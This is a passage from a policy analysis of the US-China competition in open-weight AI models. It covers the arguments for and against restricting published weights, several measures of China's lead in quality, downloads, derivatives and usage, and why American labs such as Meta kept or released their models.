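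Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who favors limits on the most powerful models, made a much stronger version of the dependence claim. In *On the Gladstone Report* (2024), he wrote that China "gets almost all its AI abilities directly from the United States". He listed spying, training with American models, seeing what was possible, and open weights as the routes. A restriction on publishing weights would have directly closed off only the last of these. The reliance on foreign research that Toner and colleagues described would also have continued, since researchers can publish a method without publishing a model.

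### Dependence as a reason not to restrict

Withers thought the United States could benefit if China depended on American models. Adversaries are tempted to rely on good ones "at the expense of their own domestic innovation", he argued, so cutting China off might push its labs to develop faster. He compared this to the dilemma over chip exports. He thought that while the American lead lasted, it might be attractive to encourage the spread of American models close to or slightly ahead of Chinese ones, and to discourage the release of the most advanced.

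This strategy depends on Chinese developers choosing American open models, and alternatives were growing quickly. Llama had eleven times as many derivatives as Alibaba's Qwen in June 2024 but only 25% more in December, according to the Center for AI Policy's *U.S. Open-Source AI Governance*. Those figures do not separate Chinese developers from others. Still, when DeepSeek made its small models in January 2025, it could start from Qwen as well as Llama.

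### Whether open models would fall further behind

Withers also thought that open models, whoever published them, might fall further behind closed ones. He expected the cost of training a leading model to exceed $1 billion within a few years if spending trends continued. Several labs might then be unable to stay near the frontier, especially if publishing weights reduced their income. Mistral had published its earlier flagship models but kept its newest, Mistral Large, closed.

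Open models faced further obstacles. Google and OpenAI had once published their main advances, but leading labs now released models without detailing their architecture or training. High-quality public text was also becoming scarce relative to computing power, which favored companies that could buy or generate data. Closed developers had begun to sell smaller, faster models at low prices, competing where open models had traditionally had an advantage.

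The argument is that fewer companies would publish their best work and that the best open model would fall further behind the best closed one. The second prediction does not follow from the first if even one well-funded lab keeps publishing. Keeping methods secret also does not fully stop other labs from catching up, because they can distill a closed model without knowing how its developer built it. Withers wrote only that these factors "may contribute" to a wider gap.

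A wider gap would have made American open weights less useful to Chinese labs, which would have weakened the case for withholding them. China could still have taken the open-weight lead, because that lead depends only on how open models compare with one another.

### Those who worried mainly about misuse

Meta released the first Llama to approved researchers in February 2023, and within days the full model was on BitTorrent. A U.S. Senate letter (2023) from Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Mark Zuckerberg how Meta had assessed the risk of such a leak. The senators worried about fraud, malware, harassment and other crime. For instance, Llama would write a note from someone pretending to be a son in need of money, while ChatGPT refused. They thought closed models were easier to update and control, "at least at this stage", but they also praised open software. The letter did not call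 for a ban or mention China.

Gladstone AI, a four-person company working under a State Department contract, went much further. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) warned of weapons of mass destruction and of losing control of AI. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move 'Decisively' to Avert 'Extinction-Level' Threat From AI*, the full report urged the authorities to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison terms for violations. Gladstone was swayed by how cheaply users could remove an open model's safeguards.

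The executive summary of the Gladstone report makes no forecast about China. In it, Harris and colleagues acknowledge that excessive regulation may harm American competitiveness and that geopolitics may make coordination harder. Jeremie Harris said in GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* that other countries' AI programs compounded the problem, but he did not predict that any would overtake the United States.

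The Gladstone report came closest to the handoff claim when it warned, according to TIME, that overregulation could strengthen foreign chip industries and so reduce American influence over the supply chain. It also recognised that better algorithms might let developers do more with less computing power, until controlling chips was no longer a way to control AI. In that case, a chip shortage would also be a weaker reason to expect China to stay behind.

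Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, told TIME that the limited reach of American law would be a problem for any ban on open models. He wondered whether open-source developers would simply move to Europe. Mowshowitz thought the answer depended on the computing threshold. He expected the very low thresholds in the Gladstone report to seriously harm American competitiveness and drive development abroad, though mostly to Britain and other friendly countries rather than China. With the higher thresholds he preferred, he expected little effect except on future models that might be dangerous. One of the Gladstone authors replied that the report's numbers were only illustrative.

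A restriction meant to prevent misuse also works less well if foreign labs publish equally capable models. NTIA wrote that the risks would persist whatever the United States did unless other capable countries also restricted open weights. Harris and colleagues wanted to extend the American rules through international law and joint controls on the AI supply chain. Until such an agreement existed, how well an American rule protected against misuse would depend on foreign labs staying behind.

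### Which views fit together

Mowshowitz held both that Chinese labs lagged behind American ones and that they depended on American open weights. These claims are compatible, because Chinese labs could be well behind in the models they could train while American weights narrowed the gap in the models they could use. But if those weights helped China a great deal, the lag in training was a poor guarantee that China would stay behind while American labs kept publishing weights.

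The claim that Chinese labs depend on American open models is much harder to reconcile with the claim that they would fill the gap if those models were restricted, because a lab that needs American weights cannot replace them. Both claims could be true at different times if Chinese labs relied on American models at first and later managed without them.

| View | Source | What would have counted against it by the end of 2025 |
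|---|---|---|
| Chinese labs trail by years | Toner and colleagues | Chinese models matching the best American ones within months |
| Chinese labs need American research | Toner and colleagues | Chinese labs keeping pace on methods that American labs had stopped publishing |
| American weights let China get around chip controls | NTIA, Withers | Leading Chinese models trained from scratch, and still improving when American open releases stalled |
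| Open models may fall further behind closed ones | Withers | A gap no wider than in April 2024 |
| An American ban would limit misuse | Harris and colleagues | Foreign labs publishing equally capable models with removable safeguards |
| Strict limits would send developers to friendly countries | Mowshowitz | Nothing, since the limits never took effect |

China's 2025 lead only partly tests the chip-control argument. A Chinese model trained from scratch did not need American weights as a starting point, but its developer may still have used American models to generate training data or to test ideas. American weights remained available throughout, so nobody observed how Chinese labs would have done without them.

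Those who doubted the China argument did not necessarily favour restriction. Toner and colleagues wanted Congress to make existing federal frameworks on AI risk enforceable, but proposed no rule about weights. Trivedi and Meysenburg doubted that China was friendly to openness, but still asked NTIA to leave open models alone. NTIA warned that American weights could help countries of concern, but also that restriction might strengthen adversaries. It advised against restricting open weights for the time being.

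## How the lead was measured and when it changed hands

A country can lead in open-weight AI by having the best models or by having the most widely used ones, and researchers measure use in several ways. Chinese models passed American ones in quality in December 2024 and in total downloads in late July 2025. They probably took the lead between those dates on two other measures of use, new derivatives and the amount of text that hosted models process.

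Most of the figures come from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 open language models and assigns each to the country where its developer is headquartered. Lambert and Brand also support the ATOM Project, a campaign for more American investment in open models, so they have some interest in drawing attention to a Chinese lead. But much of their data is public, so others can check it.

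### Model quality

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, asks users to choose between pairs of answers and converts their choices into ratings on the Elo scale used in chess. A model rated d points above another should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests, so a model with a 50-point lead should win about 57%.

Lambert and Brand compared the top-rated open model from each region over time, using ratings that Arena adjusts for the style of the answers. China passed the United States in December 2024 with DeepSeek V3, and its lead grew through January 2026. Lambert and Brand added 59.2 points to every rating from before May 19, 2025, when Arena changed its default method. This cannot have affected when China took the lead, because it raised both countries' December 2024 ratings by the same amount.

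The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines standard benchmarks into a single index. On that index too, the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in late 2024. China's top score quadrupled in 18 months and reached 68.4 in January 2026. Artificial Analysis periodically revises the index, so that score is not comparable with later ones, such as the 48.6 that Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* lists for GLM-5.3 in September 2026.

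The quality lead was smaller than the later lead in use. Lambert and Brand think this makes sense because people choosing an open model tend to take the best one available, so a slightly better model can attract many more users.

The lead also looked reversible for a time. OpenAI released its two open GPT-OSS models in August 2025, and Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* suggested that the United States "could very well have the smartest open models again in 2026", even if far fewer people used them. Lambert's lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) suggests that this had not happened by October 2026. In its timeline of key open-weight models, ten of the eleven entries after Llama 3.1 are Chinese and the other is GPT-OSS. The timeline is one researcher's selection, but Lambert has good reason to notice a strong American release.

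### Downloads

Hugging Face counts a download each time a person or program requests a model's files. Lambert and Brand add up these downloads from November 2023 and describe three periods. European models led first, thanks to Mistral 7B and Mixtral. American models took the lead after Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, and Chinese models took it after the releases of DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. By this count, European models were therefore still ahead when opponents of restriction wrote to NTIA in March 2024.

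Chinese models passed American ones in cumulative downloads in late July 2025. The totals for the year around that date show how fast the positions reversed:

| Region | Total, March 2025 | Total, March 2026 | Added in the year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion | 1.05 billion | 11.9 times |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 546 million | 4.1 times |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 98 million | 2.5 times |

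China began the year 80 million downloads behind the United States and ended it more than 420 million ahead. Chinese models accounted for about 62% of the year's new downloads and American models for 32%. American models lost the lead even though their downloads more than quadrupled.

China's total rose from 55% of America's to parity in five months, then to 159% over the next seven. Over the full twelve months, China's total grew by an average of about 23% a month and America's by about 12%. At those constant rates, China would have caught up in late September. It caught up about two months earlier, so it was gaining fastest in the spring and early summer.

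Cumulative totals also lag behind changes in monthly downloads. Between the start of March and the end of July 2025, China went from 80 million downloads behind to 23 million ahead, an average gain of more than 20 million a month. Chinese models must therefore have been ahead in monthly downloads for some time before they led in the total.

The exact date of the crossing is somewhat uncertain because Lambert and Brand changed their method that same month. Up to July 10, 2025, they used data that Hugging Face supplied for six leading developers, with suspicious spikes filtered out. From August they used their own daily counts, which covered every developer but were not filtered for spikes. The change could easily have moved the crossing by some weeks, but it could hardly explain a gap of more than 400 million in March 2026.

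### Derivatives

Download counts include people who try a model once and delete it. Publishing a derivative takes more commitment, so derivatives are better evidence of which models developers build on. Lambert and Brand count a model as a derivative if its uploader names one of the tracked models as its base. They exclude models with five downloads or fewer, and copies that only convert a model to a format for running on personal computers.

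China's share of new derivatives rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. Europe's fell from 58% in January 2024 to 4%. Qwen accounted for nearly all of the Chinese share, rising from 1% of new derivatives in January 2024 to 69%. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11%.

Qwen first appeared to pass Llama in June 2024, but Lambert and Brand attribute most of that month's spike to spam. Meta had its largest lead in the second half of 2024. Qwen's lasting rise began with Qwen 2.5 that September, and from May 2025 Qwen had 40% or more of new derivatives each month. In the Center for AI Policy's count, Llama still had 25% more derivatives than Qwen in December 2024. This fits the same history because the count includes all existing derivatives, and that total changes more slowly than the monthly share.

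Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in its spring review of the site, or more than 200,000 including every model tagged with the name. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, had more derivatives than Google and Meta combined.

### Use through OpenRouter

OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to models from many companies, can count the tokens each model processes. These counts are closer to a measure of actual use than downloads are. OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand figures for the ten most used open models each month. Among those models, the Chinese share of tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026.

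Chinese models had a majority by June 2025 at the latest, when DeepSeek V3 and R1 alone processed 75.6% of the tokens. Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero in August, after its poorly received Llama 4. (Zero here means that no Llama model was in the top ten.)

The same data suggest that a lead on OpenRouter is easy to lose. By January 2026 DeepSeek had fallen to 31.1%, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released the month before, was at 27.2%. Customers can switch models by changing a line of code. They mostly switched from one Chinese model to another, so the national lead was much steadier than any company's. Brooks and Fang had warned that Chinese models would become entrenched. Qwen's large share of derivative models is better evidence for that than these figures.

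Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) decided against using OpenRouter data in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. They thought its customers and selection of models were too limited, and its figures were skewed toward models that developers cannot reach through an API elsewhere.

### Why the published shares differ

Longpre and colleagues also found that China had narrowly passed the United States in downloads. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese ones received 17.1% of downloads and American ones 15.8%. The two teams counted different things, which is why these shares seem to conflict with Lambert and Brand's totals.

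The first difference is in which models were counted. Longpre and colleagues covered 851,000 models of every kind, including ones that generate images, transcribe speech or help search engines sort text. In a sample they classified in detail, text generation, where Qwen and DeepSeek mainly compete, made up only about a fifth of downloads in 2025.

They also credited downloads to whoever uploaded the files. Unaffiliated individuals accounted for 33.8% and international or online groups for another 23.8%, so well over half of downloads were not assigned to any country. Many of these uploaders repackage other developers' models. A group called lmstudio-community, which converts models for use on personal computers, had 16.4% of all downloads, about the same share as the United States. If it converted a Qwen model, downloads of that version counted for the group, not for China.

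Finally, they removed much more automated traffic. They counted at most one download per user per day, ignored models with fewer than 200 total downloads, and for this comparison included only models less than a year old. Many downloads of older models come from software that fetches them automatically and never uses them.

The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* attributes much higher figures to the same project, 44.2% for China and 27.9% for the United States. These probably come from the project's public dashboard, which uses raw download counts. They cannot come from the paper's data, because China's share alone is 2.7 billion downloads, more than the 2.2 billion that Longpre and colleagues analyzed for the whole world.

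In March 2026 Hugging Face reported that Chinese models had received 41% of downloads over the past year. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives the period as February 2025 to February 2026 and the American share as 36.5%, which leaves 22.5% for everyone else. But Hugging Face also wrote that individuals and groups without a clear home country account for about half of all downloads over the past four years. The 41% is therefore almost certainly a share of a smaller total, or of one that counts more repackaged models under the original developer's country.

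Shares of such different totals cannot be compared directly. The ratio of Chinese to American downloads is a better guide, because it does not depend on how much goes to everyone else:

| Source | Period | What it counts | China | US | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | August 2024 to August 2025 | All kinds of new model, repeats removed | 17.1% | 15.8% | 1.08 |
| Hugging Face, daily.dev | February 2025 to February 2026 | Downloads on Hugging Face | 41% | 36.5% | 1.12 |
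| The Decoder | 2025 | New models, probably raw counts | 44.2% | 27.9% | 1.58 |
| Lambert and Brand | March 2025 to March 2026 | Downloads of tracked language models | 62% | 32% | 1.93 |

By this comparison, 17.1% and 41% amount to nearly the same lead. All four sources put China ahead, by margins of 8% to 93%. The lead is widest for language models, which the policy argument was mostly about, and narrowest where researchers removed repeated downloads.

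### What download counts miss

Software developers often set up programs that download a small model every time they test new code. These tests can fetch the same files thousands of times without anyone using the model. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) gives the extreme example of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small text-search model that is not among the language models Lambert and Brand track. It received about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, more than all the Chinese models in Lambert and Brand's data had received in over two years.

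Qwen's many small models affect the comparison between countries because models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models were downloaded 32.9 million times, as many as everything published by Nvidia, OpenAI, Mistral and three well-known Chinese labs combined.

By March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen had 942 million downloads, or 82% of all downloads of Chinese models. Meta's Llama, which Qwen had overtaken in September 2025, had 476 million. All other Chinese models together had about 208 million, fewer than the 247 million for American models other than Llama. China's lead in downloads therefore depended mostly on Alibaba. If Alibaba had stopped publishing, as Meta largely did, the United States would still have been ahead on this measure.

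Repeated downloads seem to inflate Qwen's total in particular. In Lambert and Brand's data, Qwen has several times as many downloads as DeepSeek. Longpre and colleagues, who counted each user only once a day, found DeepSeek ahead among models created in the year to August 2025, with 9.6% of downloads to Qwen's 4.6%. Some of the difference between the two studies must come from the wider range of models Longpre and colleagues covered and from repackaged copies of Qwen, so the difference does not show how large the inflation is.

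Download counts can also understate use. A company can download a model once, copy it to thousands of its own machines and serve millions of customers, and Hugging Face will record one download. Cloud providers also keep their own copies. This hides use of large models more than small ones, and it affects both countries. The counts also omit downloads from ModelScope, a rival site run by Alibaba, which probably understates the Chinese figures. Lambert and Brand answer that all the usage data available to them point the same way. That is good evidence for China's lead but weaker evidence for its exact size.

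Lambert and Brand devised the Relative Adoption Metric to compare models of different sizes fairly. It divides a model's downloads a given number of days after release by those of the tenth most downloaded model of similar size at the same age. A score of 1 means the model has just reached the top ten.

American models do much better on this measure. The larger GPT-OSS model, with about 120 billion parameters, scored 19.2 after a week and 20.3 after six months. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, of similar size, scored 19.4 after two weeks and 11.0 after two months. DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7, both much larger, stayed below 1 throughout, but GLM-5, another Chinese model, reached 20.2 after a month. The American scores are also partly due to weak competition, since few developers had published popular models with 100 to 250 billion parameters.

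The gap between the two countries is smaller among the most downloaded individual models than in total downloads. Lambert and Brand sort models into seven size classes, and in May 2026 American models had the most downloads in four of them: two Llama models and the two GPT-OSS models. Chinese models led the two smallest classes and the largest. Lifetime download counts favor older models, which helps Llama. GPT-OSS did not have that advantage, so its success shows that developers would still adopt a good open model from a leading American lab in large numbers.

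### Models used in research

Published papers provide a check that test programs cannot distort. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched about 21 million scientific articles for the names of language models. Software then used the surrounding text to separate papers whose research used a model from those that only mentioned one, and excluded statements about using AI to help write the paper. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

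The 40% of papers that used a single family of models are the most informative, because papers that compare several families often include a model just for completeness. Among the single-family papers, the share using OpenAI's GPT models fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in 2026. Open-weight models reached 44.0%, including 22.0% for Qwen. Llama peaked at 12.0% in 2025, then dropped to 8.6%. Chinese models made up 60.5% of open-weight use overall, which was a clear lead but a smaller share than they had of new derivatives or OpenRouter traffic.

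Much of that lead comes from researchers in China. After adjusting for other differences between papers, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of the 2026 single-family papers with Chinese institutional affiliations used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. For other open-weight models, the figures were 15.0% and 18.5%. Papers with no visible link to China were therefore about twice as likely to use a non-Chinese open model as a Chinese one.

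This qualifies the prediction that the whole world would adopt Chinese models if they were the best open ones available. Hugging Face likewise finds that people tend to use models from their own region most. Scientists may differ from software companies, which care more about price, and papers appear months after researchers choose a model. Even so, the national totals show little about who is downloading the models, and part of China's lead in use comes from demand within China.

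### The lead in late 2026

Chinese models still held most of the top places among the most popular open models on Hugging Face in the site's autumn report, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news summary, *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). By then, developers had made more than 170,000 derivatives of Qwen. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August, received more than 13,000 likes in its first month, a record for the site, though likes measure attention and often don't reflect how much a model is used.

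American companies had also begun building on Chinese weights. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), a news report on Hugging Face's summer figures, says that most American open releases above 100 billion parameters between January and July 2026 were adaptations of Chinese models. Many were only compressed or converted versions, which is a shallow kind of reliance, and chipmakers such as AMD publish some of these to suit their own hardware. In 2024 the worry had been about Chinese labs adapting American weights, but by 2026 the borrowing among large models ran mostly the other way. In five of those seven months, no American lab released an original open model with 130 billion parameters or more, while the largest Chinese release was never below 754 billion.

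Several American labs published stronger models in the autumn. 凤凰网科技 reports that Inkling-2-Mini, from the start-up Thinking Machines, gained likes faster than any earlier Western model, and that Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had 2.4 million downloads and Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B had 1.3 million.

*Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports that Chinese models processed 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week to November 22, 2026. These totals include closed models, so they are not comparable with the earlier share of 72.7%. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reports a count for the week to October 11 in which Chinese models processed 87 trillion of 172 trillion tokens and American models processed 19 trillion. The remaining tokens are not assigned to a country, so the American share may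 be larger than it looks.

In both reports, the unbroken run of weekly Chinese leads begins in the week ending May 3, 2026. Chinese models had overtaken American open models on OpenRouter about a year before they established this steady lead over American models of all kinds. OpenRouter carries only a small part of the world's AI traffic, since most customers of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google deal with those companies directly. On Vercel, a cloud platform for web developers, open models of any nationality handled nearly a third of AI requests in June 2026, according to 龙, in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*.

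### The gap to closed models

The most capable AI models are closed and American, so none of these measures shows that China leads in AI as a whole. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 closed models held the top four places on Artificial Analysis's index and open models held the next four. The best open model was three points behind the leader and cost 60% as much to use.

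Researchers often express the gap as the time open models take to match what closed ones have achieved. The research group Epoch AI puts the average at about four months. Mozilla made its own estimate with data from METR, an organization that measures the length of the tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. The best closed models managed tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones did. The length closed models can handle has been doubling every 5.5 months, so open models were 0.8 of a doubling behind, or about 4.4 months. Mozilla describes this as a simplified calculation. It also found that open models were improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months, so these figures show no sign of the widening gap that Withers thought possible in 2024.

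Hugging Face estimated in autumn that the gap was two to five months, according to 凤凰网科技. The gap varies widely by task. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved 69% of the problems, against 70% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 74% for the leader. GLM-5.3 cost $3.99 per task, compared with $13.41 for Fable 5. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%, and most of the other open models scored below 10%.

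## Why American labs held back

The best AI models are American and closed, so American companies could have taken the open-weight lead in performance by publishing their weights, and no law stopped them. This is a problem for the handoff claim, which assumed that American firms would keep releasing strong open models if the government left them alone. Some defenders of the claim reply that the government never really left them alone, because the prospect of restriction, along with other rules that burden open developers, drove American labs toward closed models even though no restriction passed.

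### The argument that the threat was enough

The fullest version of the argument that regulatory uncertainty held back American labs comes from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) describe a wave of hostile proposals and warnings after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Developers could not know which proposals would pass, and Ramaswamy and Perault ask why a developer would release a model openly if doing so carried more regulatory risk than offering a closed product. They write that the uncertainty "likely cast a shadow over open source development" and that this helped China take the lead.

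Legal risk could plausibly discourage open releases, because a developer can adapt a closed service when the law changes but cannot recall an open model. Some bills also contained duties that an open developer could hardly meet. Early versions of New York's RAISE Act applied to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, and a developer elsewhere cannot know where people run its downloaded weights. Ramaswamy and Perault also warn that a law requiring developers to revoke licenses would amount to a ban, since open licenses are irrevocable.

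But they claim only that the uncertainty deterred "some developers". They do not name any of these developers, identify a cancelled release, or estimate how much of China's lead the uncertainty explains. Their firm also has a financial interest in the policies they recommend.

Ben Horowitz, the firm's co-founder, appears to go further. According to a16z's summary of its podcast episode *Ben Horowitz* (2026), President Biden's team "played Manhattan Project with closed models" while Chinese developers took over open-source AI, and American policy "locked American innovation behind walls". The firm's wording may be sharper than his own. In a talk at Columbia Business School, he argued that secrecy could not protect the American lead, since even the Manhattan Project had spies, and that the United States should compete as "an open society, which means everybody can contribute". The school's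 account of the talk quotes him directly but does not mention Biden.

The Biden administration's record does not fit this explanation well. NTIA advised against restricting open weights, and the export controls that BIS announced in January 2025 covered closed models but exempted open ones. Ramaswamy and Perault count both decisions as signs that policy was shifting toward openness. The best American models were already closed by June 2023, four months before Biden's executive order on AI. a16z's summary gives no example of an official urging a lab to keep a model closed, though officials can convey a preference without issuing a rule.

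### Zuckerberg's complaint about data and distillation

On August 10, 2026, Mark Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* that foreign labs had several advantages in open-source AI because American labs "have to comply with many additional restrictions on training data". He also wanted American policy to protect distillation, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". He argued that the United States would not lead in open models without changes in both areas.

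He did not say which rules he meant. Whatever they are, they affect how a company trains a model, and a lab must follow them whether or not it publishes the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google work under the same American law and still produce the world's best models. Rules on data could make all American models somewhat worse, but they would not explain why companies with excellent models keep them closed.

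Publishing weights might add to the legal risk. Copyright holders can search a downloaded model for memorized text as long as they like, and its developer cannot filter the outputs or replace every copy. This would be a reason to keep a model closed, but Zuckerberg does not mention it.

His point about distillation is stronger. A lab that is catching up has much more to gain from copying others than the lab with the best model does. Most open developers are catching up, so limits on distillation probably hurt them more. Meta partly avoided the problem because it had a large model of its own. It trained Muse Glimmer, the small open model it released with the essay, by distilling its closed Muse Spark (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*).

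American companies disagree about how the law should treat distillation. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the government for help against large-scale distillation. They want more legal protection for closed models, while Zuckerberg wants fewer limits on learning from them.

Zuckerberg does not name a release that any of these rules prevented. He says Meta returned to open weights when it did because its new AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, was now "up and running". He was still asking for the legal changes on the day Meta released Muse Glimmer, so the existing rules did not prevent that release.

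### How Meta turned away from open weights and back

Meta matters most here because it had published the leading American open models. Its retreat began after Llama 4, which it introduced in April 2025 in three versions, Scout, Maverick and Behemoth. The largest, Behemoth, had 2 trillion parameters, according to Analytics India Magazine. Developers were unimpressed with the versions they could use. Meta delayed Behemoth for months, and executives including Alexandr Wang, its new chief AI officer, discussed abandoning it, according to press reports summarized in Engadget's *Meta is reportedly working on a new AI model called 'Avocado'*. Reuters wrote in August 2026 that Llama 4's poor reception had forced Meta to change its strategy.

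On July 30, 2025, Zuckerberg wrote in a public note that superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025). An analyst asked him about this on an earnings call the same day. Zuckerberg replied that his thinking had not particularly changed, that Meta had never opened everything, and that he expected it to keep sharing leading open models. But he said some models were becoming too big for most outsiders to run, and he wondered whether sharing those would be "primarily helping competitors" (Meta, 2025).

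In that answer, he gave investors competition and safety as his reasons and did not mention regulation. The Trump administration had endorsed open models in its AI Action Plan the same month. He might still have had legal worries that he did not state.

The cost of Meta's AI program was also rising. Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, said on the same call that generative AI would not be a meaningful source of revenue that year or the next, and by August 2026 Reuters put the company's planned spending on AI infrastructure for the year at up to $145 billion. Zuckerberg had argued in 2024 that publishing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue, because Meta did not depend on selling access to models. That argument no longer applied once Meta wanted to sell access. Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) reported that by December the company was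 working toward a model customers would pay to use. People familiar with the plans said this model, codenamed Avocado and due the next spring, might be closed.

eWeek's *‘Avocado’ Marks Meta’s Pivot From Open Source* reports that some people at Meta were also frustrated that foreign competitors, including Chinese labs, had used Llama's architecture to build rival products. They may have had cases like 01.AI in mind. If the report is right, Chinese borrowing from Llama helped persuade Meta to stop publishing without a government order.

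Meta announced Muse Spark on April 8, 2026, in *Introducing Muse Spark*, and kept the model's weights closed. It was probably the model codenamed Avocado. *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, calls Muse Spark Meta's first AI model in a year, which means Meta had still not released Behemoth.

Wang later gave a safety reason for this, telling Bloomberg that the model had "triggered some high risk areas" early in training, particularly in biology (quoted in Telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*). This is the closest thing to direct evidence of why a particular American release stayed closed, and the reason was the model's capabilities rather than a law or a lawsuit.

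Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* supports Wang's account. Under the company's risk framework, Muse Spark counted as "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before Meta added safeguards such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring users for persistent misuse. Neither safeguard works reliably once the weights are public, so Meta could judge the same model acceptable as a service but too dangerous to publish.

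The added danger from publishing Muse Spark is less clear. Meta also tested three unnamed open models on difficult steps in making biological and chemical weapons. One of them outscored Muse Spark on the biological steps, 56.3 to 50.0, and tied it at 92.0 on practical execution, but trailed 53.3 to 66.7 on the chemical steps. An attacker could already download a model about as capable in some of these areas. Bloomberg's report about selling access also came four months before the launch. Meta may have had both safety and commercial reasons from the start, since Wang dates the risk findings to early training. Nothing public shows which mattered more.

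Meta then reversed course again. It released Muse Glimmer in August 2026 and promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a later, more advanced version of the model it had kept closed in April. It released those weights on October 15 as Muse Spark Open, which it announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. Meta claimed first place for it only among American open models.

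The return had commercial motives too. Nolan suggests that Meta wanted to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, distinguish itself from those companies, and gain a political argument for government support. Reuters adds that businesses had become wary of rising AI bills, which made cheaper open models attractive.

Being behind does not fully explain why companies open their models. That explanation fits Meta in August 2026, but Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April, when it also trailed its rivals in coding and in work as an agent.

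Meta has not committed to publishing everything since. When it launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it had not yet decided whether to release the weights, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. The article adds that European law gives a company little reason to choose either way. The EU's AI Act spares developers of genuinely open models some paperwork, but if a model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk, its developer has the same duties whether the model is open or closed.

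### Why the other labs publish so little

Most leading American labs sell access to their models. If OpenAI or Anthropic published its best model, any cloud company could offer it without paying to train it, and competitors could adapt it. This is enough to explain why a company would keep its models closed even if it did not fear regulation.

Protecting revenue does not fully explain why the labs keep older models closed, since these bring in less money. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, attributes this partly to fear of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Closed models can be distilled too, but their developers can look for suspicious accounts and cut them off. Someone who has the weights can generate as much training data as their own computers allow, without the developer knowing. An old model's outputs may still be good enough to train a competitor's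 smaller model.

The Manhattan Institute also argues that Chinese models gained users because American open releases are voluntary and irregular. A company that builds its product on an open model wants to know that a better version is coming. But Meta's releases were voluntary and still fairly regular, with Llama 2 in July 2023, Llama 3 and 3.1 in April and July 2024, and Llama 4 in April 2025. Developers could reasonably have expected more until Meta changed its strategy. After that, no other leading American lab had a comparable series they could move to.

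The leading labs want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation by Chinese firms. The institute proposes that Congress grant it to labs that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. The proposal makes sense only if the labs would not release enough open models on their own. Like a16z, the institute wants more American open models, but it sees the labs' incentives as a larger obstacle than Ramaswamy and Perault do.

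OpenAI's one major open release of 2025 also looks like a response to competition. In January, after the success of DeepSeek's R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about opening its models. In March he announced plans for an open model, and in August OpenAI released the two GPT-OSS models (Nolan 2025, *Open-source AI is 'China's game right now'*). OpenAI designed them as cheaper alternatives to its best models, which it continued to sell.

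Nvidia has less reason to hold back. It earns its money from chips, so people who download its Nemotron models for free may still become customers.

### Did releases fall when the threat rose?

If labs held back because they feared restriction, they should have released fewer open models when restriction looked likely and more when it looked unlikely. The threat was probably greatest between September 2023, when two senators proposed licenses for advanced models, and September 2024, when Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047. It then receded, but rose again for a time in the summer of 2026. The ratings below are rough judgments based on the bills and official statements of the time.

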